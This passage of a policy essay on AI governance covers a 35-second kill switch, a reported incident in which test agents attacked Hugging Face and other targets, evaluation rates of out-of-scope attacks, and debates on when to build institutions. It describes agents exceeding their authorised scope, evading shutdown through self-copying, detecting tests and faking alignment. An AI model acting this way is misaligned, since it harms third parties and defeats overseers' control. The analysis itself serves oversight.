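2. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that number.
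3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room cancels the number, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails, so an attacker can't free a model by crashing the system.

The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reported. If it lasted five hours, which is only an illustration, the agents averaged about 33 actions every 35 seconds, the length of the delay in Control Room. That is a small part of the attack, so the time people or monitors take to notice a problem matters far more than this delay.

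The design also assumes that the model is running on OpenAI's machines. A model that had copied itself to rented servers elsewhere would not need permission, and this case matters most for step 1. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many alarms were false.

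In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The August pause would very likely have happened without any framework, since the attack had already embarrassed the company. The September pause depended more on preparation, because without the monitor OpenAI might not have known there was anything to stop. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that testing before release changes what a company does, because it followed from a test result that outsiders had not seen. For both pauses, the public has only OpenAI's word on how much training stopped and whether the new controls justified restarting it.

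### What outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack in the summer and published their findings in late August. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious the security failures were, or how effectively the company had responded. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but not say whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

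No law gave METR and Redwood Research access, so their investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. It also depended on both organisations already having people who could make sense of the records. Groups founded after the attack could hardly have done the same work in six weeks. But investigators who need a company's consent have a reason to stay on good terms with it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep AI companies willing to work with them.

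The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The institute's results, which The Next Web reported in September, raise doubts about OpenAI's own results. In a fully simulated setting, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, through software those targets relied on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

OpenAI's tests had suggested that Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's engineers took the hardest hacking tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

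Both sets of results could be correct. A model that is better at hacking completes more of the attacks it begins, so the British figures partly measure skill. Astra may also have learned to avoid the kind of target OpenAI's engineers had in mind after July without becoming equally careful elsewhere. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have had a much more favourable view of the model. The British results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began.

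Some incidents stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of this only when Reuters reported it in September. The news site Bot Mutiny lists access to an Australian Medicare portal among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)), and that breach also came to light late. We cannot tell from voluntary disclosure how many other incidents there are.

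### State laws and the reporting gap

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but these laws probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack. In Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, two specialists in AI law go through the definition, which is the same in all three states. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

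- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It does this outside an evaluation that the developer designed to bring out such behaviour.
- The incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the second condition, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, which is hard to define for an AI agent. The catastrophe condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They also pointed out that officials often could not tell whether an incident met these conditions until they had the information a report would contain.

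California's officials came to a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. (New York could not have required one in any case, because its law takes effect only in January 2027, according to WXXI News.)

This is a poor result for SB 53, whose main purpose is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies the means to check what they claim. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. But lawmakers learned about the most informative incident of the year from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and OpenAI was free to say much less.

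Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress wrote to him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July attack, though he was running for Congress when he said so and had an interest in being proved right. An auditor who came once a year might easily have missed a weakness in one test environment. But a state with its own auditors could have asked the questions that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to ask.

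The attack quickly led OpenAI to ask for a tougher version of SB 53, a California law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

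In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also told them to speed up the implementation of two recent laws (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

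On 18 November the governor published recommendations from a panel of four experts. The panel proposes that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and that the state license auditors and perhaps choose which auditor examines which company. Under the proposals, the state could also limit the use of AI to design more AI, and could order a company to shut a model down if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, such an order would take effect at once and the developer could then challenge it in court.

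None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). An attack this prominent would probably have led to new proposals in California regardless of its existing laws. But SB 53 and the two newer laws gave the state a head start, because it already had an office to receive reports and legislators had already agreed on how to approve auditors. Those laws mattered less for Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit, which tries to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' attacks, because people could sue companies for damage long before AI safety laws existed.

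### The European Union asks questions

The EU gained much stronger powers three weeks after the attack. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales, which would be $1.2 billion for a hypothetical company that sells $40 billion a year. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

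The Commission has used the mildest of these powers. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. Both companies had already published documents about their incidents, but the office considered these insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

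The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, and both companies were testing theirs. A Commission official told journalists that the Act does not apply during tests, but does if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If courts reject the official's reading, the EU's law will have much the same gap as California's, because a model can do damage before its developer offers it to anyone.

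Even so, of the entries in the table, this one most clearly needed a structure built in advance. Without the AI Act, a European official could have asked an American company for its security records, but the company could have ignored the request. The EU was less firm about other parts of the Act. Six days before the new powers began, it postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July. Those duties cover settings such as hiring and education, so the delay did not affect the summer's incidents. It does show that governments can postpone an early rule just before it takes effect.

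### The White House accord

The US federal government relied mostly on promises. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all artificial intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and a board committee reviews the audits.

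The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the president called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At first it was unclear what keeping the promise would involve, but in December officials and the companies agreed on some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, though each company chooses its own.

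This accord wasn't ready when the attacks happened, so it can't count as a success for early governance. It may also have changed little at the companies that signed it, since OpenAI had already strengthened its monitoring in August. It could have the most effect on signatories that had fewer precautions.

Existing law may turn out to be more forceful. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and lawyers at Baker Botts expect the agency to compel executives to testify. But consumer law deals with how companies treat their customers, so it is poorly suited to cases where a model causes damage during an internal test.

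### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a direct channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which differ little except that the White House writes "SI" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Scher and colleagues had suggested secure lines between officials as a first step towards the treaty they proposed, so this is at least a move in that direction.

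Before a second summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also planned to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, either side will find it hard to show that the other has broken the agreement.

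The dialogue is a new structure for handling future emergencies, and the summer's attacks probably helped bring it about. It will be useful only if a government is willing to report an incident that makes its own companies look careless. In 2026, American companies kept several incidents quiet for months, which gives some reason for doubt. An inspection agreement also does not seem close, because Trump said around the time of the November summit that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

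### Voluntary promises under competition

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped a promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's capability is public, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. Anthropic's new policy comes close to making this a rule. If every developer adopted it, none would have to pause while the race stayed close, which is when danger is greatest in the model.

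On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training, the most expensive stage of development, for its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest. He said Anthropic had decided to require better security and better evidence about the model's values before training it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he ruled out a safety incident as the reason. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay.

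This year's events give some support to early governance. OpenAI had already defined a dangerous capability when it appeared, a monitor caught a model that had got onto the internet, and two leading companies gave up weeks of training. A sceptic could answer that the promises mattered least when they were hardest to keep. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause before the pledge was tested, and OpenAI released its first Critical model within a month of the first warning. The sceptic has the stronger case about what the promises required. Anthropic's delay came nine months after its policy had stopped promising one, so the old pledge can hardly explain it, unless years of making such commitments had changed what people at the company thought was normal.

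Anthropic's finances may partly explain its decision. Eleven days before the announcement, it had raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history, so it could afford a six-week delay. Its decision is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do if it were short of money and a few weeks behind a rival.

Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough and wants Congress to write them into law. His proposals would require developers to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, the stages at which the damage occurred in 2026. They would also let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Without such a law, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough to start training.

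## Should institutions be built now or closer to AGI?

California had a reporting law in force before the Hugging Face attack, but its definition of a critical incident didn't cover the attack. If lawmakers had waited, they would have written a better definition, but it would have come too late to apply that summer. Anyone who makes rules for a new technology faces a similar choice between acting early and waiting to learn more.

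### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from unsealed roads. The commission could still have influenced how cities would grow around the car, but its members didn't know this was needed.

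Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. That suits most uses of AI but not takeover, which by definition people can't reverse, so the first clear evidence of a mistake might come after the last chance to correct it. If step 1 is true, the deadline is even earlier, because rules against building a dangerous system are useful only until someone builds one.

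### The case for waiting

Later rules can draw on better evidence. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Negotiators added them over the following years. If the EU had passed the draft quickly, the law would have lacked specific rules for the systems that worried people most by 2026.

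Early rules can also send effort to the wrong place. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its safety framework, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old framework put great weight on stopping thieves from copying model weights. He worries that the company consequently neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it more secure in general. But he also credits the framework with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. (He was defending a change he had pushed for, so he had a reason to dwell on the old version's faults.)

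A third reason to wait is that more capable AI could help design the institutions. It might predict the effects of a regulation or search a draft treaty for loopholes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe the extreme version of this argument before criticising it. On this view, people should work only on alignment now, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over regardless of other preparations and an aligned one can solve the remaining problems.

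MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology and on technology for shaping human preferences until later, while a few people build expertise in the meantime.

The argument is much weaker for rules about AI itself. A system able to draft a good treaty on dangerous AI might be one of the systems the treaty should restrict, and a misaligned one could leave a loophole that its users don't notice. Officials may also lack access to capable systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs can't easily use the best models, and changing the procurement rules takes time.

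### What cannot wait

Institutions take years to build. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. If an intelligence explosion went as fast as Chan and colleagues think possible, a legislature that started work on the day AI took over all AI research would probably still be debating when AI progress was ten times faster.

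To show how such a pace would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

AI could speed up the drafting of laws, but hearings, elections and notice periods would still follow human schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Political terms last years, so voters may elect the people who will govern during an intelligence explosion well before it starts.

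Early agreements can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the Outer Space Treaty has been in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and see this as a reason to influence new agreements while governments are still writing them. One of Aguirre's critics cited the same treaty as a bad rule that nobody could repeal. Durability makes early drafting more important, but it also makes mistakes in the draft more harmful.

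The most serious problem with waiting is that whoever gains power first may block later rules. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country before superintelligence exists. That group would then control the superintelligence and would be very unlikely to use it to restore the old balance of power. Some people who could object now will also lose their influence. For example, AI researchers can refuse to work for a reckless company today, but refusing will have little effect once AI does their jobs.

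Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree while neither knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. As an illustration, suppose each has an even chance of winning, and a country values resources at the square root of its share. Without a deal, the winner takes everything, and each country's expected value is 0.5. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 20%, each country's expected value rises to 0.67.

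After the race, though, the winner's share would be worth 1 if it broke the promise and 0.89 if it kept it. Signing early makes agreement possible, but the winner could still break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such credible commitments are very hard to arrange. The promise would need a means of enforcement, such as AI systems that both countries had inspected and that would refuse an order to break the agreement.

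### Ord's analysis of timing

Some of these arguments favor building institutions now and others favor waiting, and which are stronger depends on the task. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord sorted the considerations into five effects.

- Nearsightedness favours later work. The further off a risk is, the harder it is to tell what will help, so early work may address the wrong problem.
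- Course setting favours earlier work, because a change of direction does more good the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement, such as education, also pays off for longer if it comes early.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for instance by recruiting people who recruit others.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that must follow one another. Nobody can build the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders they hire.

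Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growing the field or setting its direction was worth ten times as much as it would be later. These rough guesses relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away.

His more recent forecast, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. He gives a median date of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, with about a one in five chance within five years. He warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until events are under way, when only blunt and hasty responses remain.

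Under Ord's forecast, an institution that takes five years to build has about an 80% chance of being ready before AGI if governments start now. If they wait seven years, it will be ready in 2038 and the chance falls to 50%. Assuming the institution is useless if AGI arrives first, waiting is worthwhile only if the later version would be at least 1.6 times as good. Waiting is clearly better for work that nearsightedness makes ten times less valuable today, but worse for work that could be done nearly as well now.

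Training experts belongs in the second group. Training takes years, and trained people can teach others and move to whichever problem turns out to matter. Ord warns that a movement may change its values or collapse if it grows too quickly, but this is a reason to grow carefully rather than to start late.

Detailed rules are the hardest to write early because they depend most on circumstances that are difficult to foresee. Ord points out that nine years before his 2026 essay there were no large language models, and that by 2035 the leading companies, the main technologies and the balance between the United States and China could all be different. A law that names today's training methods could be obsolete by then. Still, drafting early is probably less of a disadvantage than it was in 2014, because AGI is much closer. A government that wants to hedge against AGI arriving early needs at least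 a rough draft ready.

Building verification technology depends mostly on steps that have to be done in sequence. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they had destroyed nuclear bombers by sawing the aircraft in half in view of the other side's spy planes. He thinks people come up with ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time.

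For AI chips, engineers would have to invent a tamper-resistant monitoring mechanism, let others attack it, build it into new chips and wait for those chips to replace the old ones. If research took two years, chip design another two and replacement three, the whole process would take seven years. On Ord's forecast, the chance that AGI would arrive first is somewhere between 20% and 50%. (The seven years are an illustration, and Ord himself is least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.)

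Verification tools can also be developed before detailed rules. Engineers can build a chip that reliably records how much computing it has done, even if nobody yet knows what the legal limit should be. Governments can set the limit later, but they can't quickly add the recording mechanism to millions of chips already in use.

### Dafoe's assets

Dafoe's 2020 essay offers another reason to start before the details are clear. In his model, AI governance researchers first produce assets that decision-makers later use. These include written answers, but also competent advisers, a shared understanding of the risks, and experts whom a president or chief executive already trusts.

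Dafoe contrasts this with what he calls the product model, which values research mainly for its written results. That model suits vaccine research, where the aim is a usable vaccine. For AI governance, he estimates that perhaps 80% of the research's value lies outside the written answers. If he is right, the work that goes into a plan keeps about 80% of its value even if the plan goes completely out of date.

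The 80% figure is Dafoe's judgement, and nobody has found a way to measure the value of an adviser's credibility against that of a report. He was also leading a research centre at the time and had an interest in his field's growth. He adds that written products become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer, so even if 80% was right in 2020, the figure may be lower now.

He predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, as the first plans for nuclear control did. But people learn about the problem by writing one, and they can use that knowledge when they have to write the real plan. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack fits this account fairly well, since it relied on the investigators' existing skills rather than a ready-made plan.

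Expertise and credibility built early can also decay. Experts take jobs at the companies they used to study, as Dafoe did, and may then be less free to criticise them. Ord worries that if AGI comes late, the public may stop listening to people who spent years warning that it was close.

### Rules that adjust themselves

Some rules are designed to avoid the dilemma by leaving part of the decision until later. An if-then commitment sets a safeguard now that applies only once AI reaches a stated ability. A transparency law makes developers publish what they know, so that lawmakers can write stronger rules when they have evidence. An expiry clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Emergency powers let officials act quickly under conditions that a legislature has approved beforehand.

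| Design | If AGI comes sooner than expected | If AGI comes later than expected | If nobody recognises a dangerous system in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A model reaches the threshold before anyone has built the safeguards. | The threshold describes an outdated danger, or developers have abandoned it. | The safeguards never take effect. |
| Transparency first | Lawmakers have reports but no stronger law. | Reporting becomes a routine that few people check. | Developers honestly report that the system is safe. |
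| Expiry clause | A bad rule is still in force when it matters most. | A good rule lapses too early. | Lawmakers see no harm and let the rule lapse. |
| Emergency powers | Officials have the authority but no trained staff. | Leaders have many years in which to misuse the powers. | Nobody declares an emergency. |

Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). His main example is a model that could advise someone with a college education but no special expertise on making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If that advice would give the person a substantial chance of succeeding (he suggests more than 10%) with perhaps $50,000 and six months, the developer must reliably prevent users from getting it and terrorists from stealing the model. If the developer can't do this, it must delay.

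People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can both support such a rule. Someone who expects the ability next year gets safeguards soon, and someone who expects it in 30 years thinks the rule will require little more than some testing. Because tests are imperfect, Karnofsky would require the safeguards when a model seems to be getting close to the ability.

By 2026 Karnofsky had found a flaw in this design, which assumed that a model would cross a single line and that the evidence would be clear enough to persuade governments. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it.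 A company that stopped work at that stage might seem to be raising a false alarm.

An expensive safeguard also gives a developer a reason not to find that its model has reached the threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for the policy rewrite that dropped its promise to pause. People can also get used to AI abilities that once seemed alarming. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that someone writing thresholds in 2020 might well have included AI that pretends to be aligned, which researchers have since observed. The post proposes that companies honour the commitments they would have made then.

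MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a trigger to deal with this gradual acceptance. Governments could agree now to treat an intelligence explosion as having begun once AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. That share is hard to measure, because counting lines of code could give a much earlier date than counting good research ideas, and most of the data would come from the developers.

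Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), wants governments to begin with transparency laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He fears that detailed rules written too early would require tests that waste time without making anyone safer, and that the backlash would discredit later safety laws. He thinks strong evidence of danger, if it emerges, would justify equally strong rules.

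This approach is sensible given how little is known, but it needs time for at least two rounds of lawmaking. Amodei thinks AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away. If the second law took as long as the EU's, it would come well after the systems it was meant to govern. Amodei's own position changed faster than the law did, and by the end of November he was already asking Congress for much stronger rules.

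Transparency laws can also only make developers disclose what they know. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that some of its safety tests were tests. When the company's researchers altered another model's internals so that it treated a test as real use, the model became more misaligned. A developer could therefore publish all its test results and still unintentionally mislead the public.

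Expiry clauses address the worry that bad rules are hard to repeal, but their effect depends on who wants the rule to survive. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, but security agencies wanted to keep their powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent. The gun lobby wanted the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons to end, and Congress let it expire in 2004.

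A law that restricts AI companies looks more like the weapons ban. Its opponents would only need to prevent a vote to renew it, and they might be far richer by the expiry date than when the law passed. If the main fear is that early winners will block later rules, an expiry clause makes that easier. Letting an agency revise the details, as the NIH did with its guidelines on recombinant DNA, corrects mistakes without requiring supporters to pass the law again.

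**Emergency powers.** A government could get legal authority to order a shutdown long before it needed to use it, as California's expert panel has proposed. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, another LessWrong post, suggests that countries sign a treaty now that takes effect when AI reaches agreed red lines. One objection is that countries would keep racing toward dangerous AI and hope they could stop in time. Signing early would settle the legal question, but countries would also need inspectors, a tested way to switch off the right machines, and an agreed procedure for deciding that a model had crossed a red line.

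Emergency powers are also useful to someone planning an AI-enabled coup, and governments are often slow to give them up. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year since. A safer version would let officials stop an AI system for a few days, and a court or legislature would have to approve any extension. Officials would have no power to take over the system and use it themselves.

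If-then commitments, transparency laws and emergency powers require somebody to recognise the danger. Inspectors can enforce a limit on computing power, like the one in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, without recognising the danger, because they only have to count chips and operations. However, such a limit also stops harmless systems, and better algorithms weaken it over time. Governments that doubt their tests for danger could still use it as a backstop and relax it if the tests improve.
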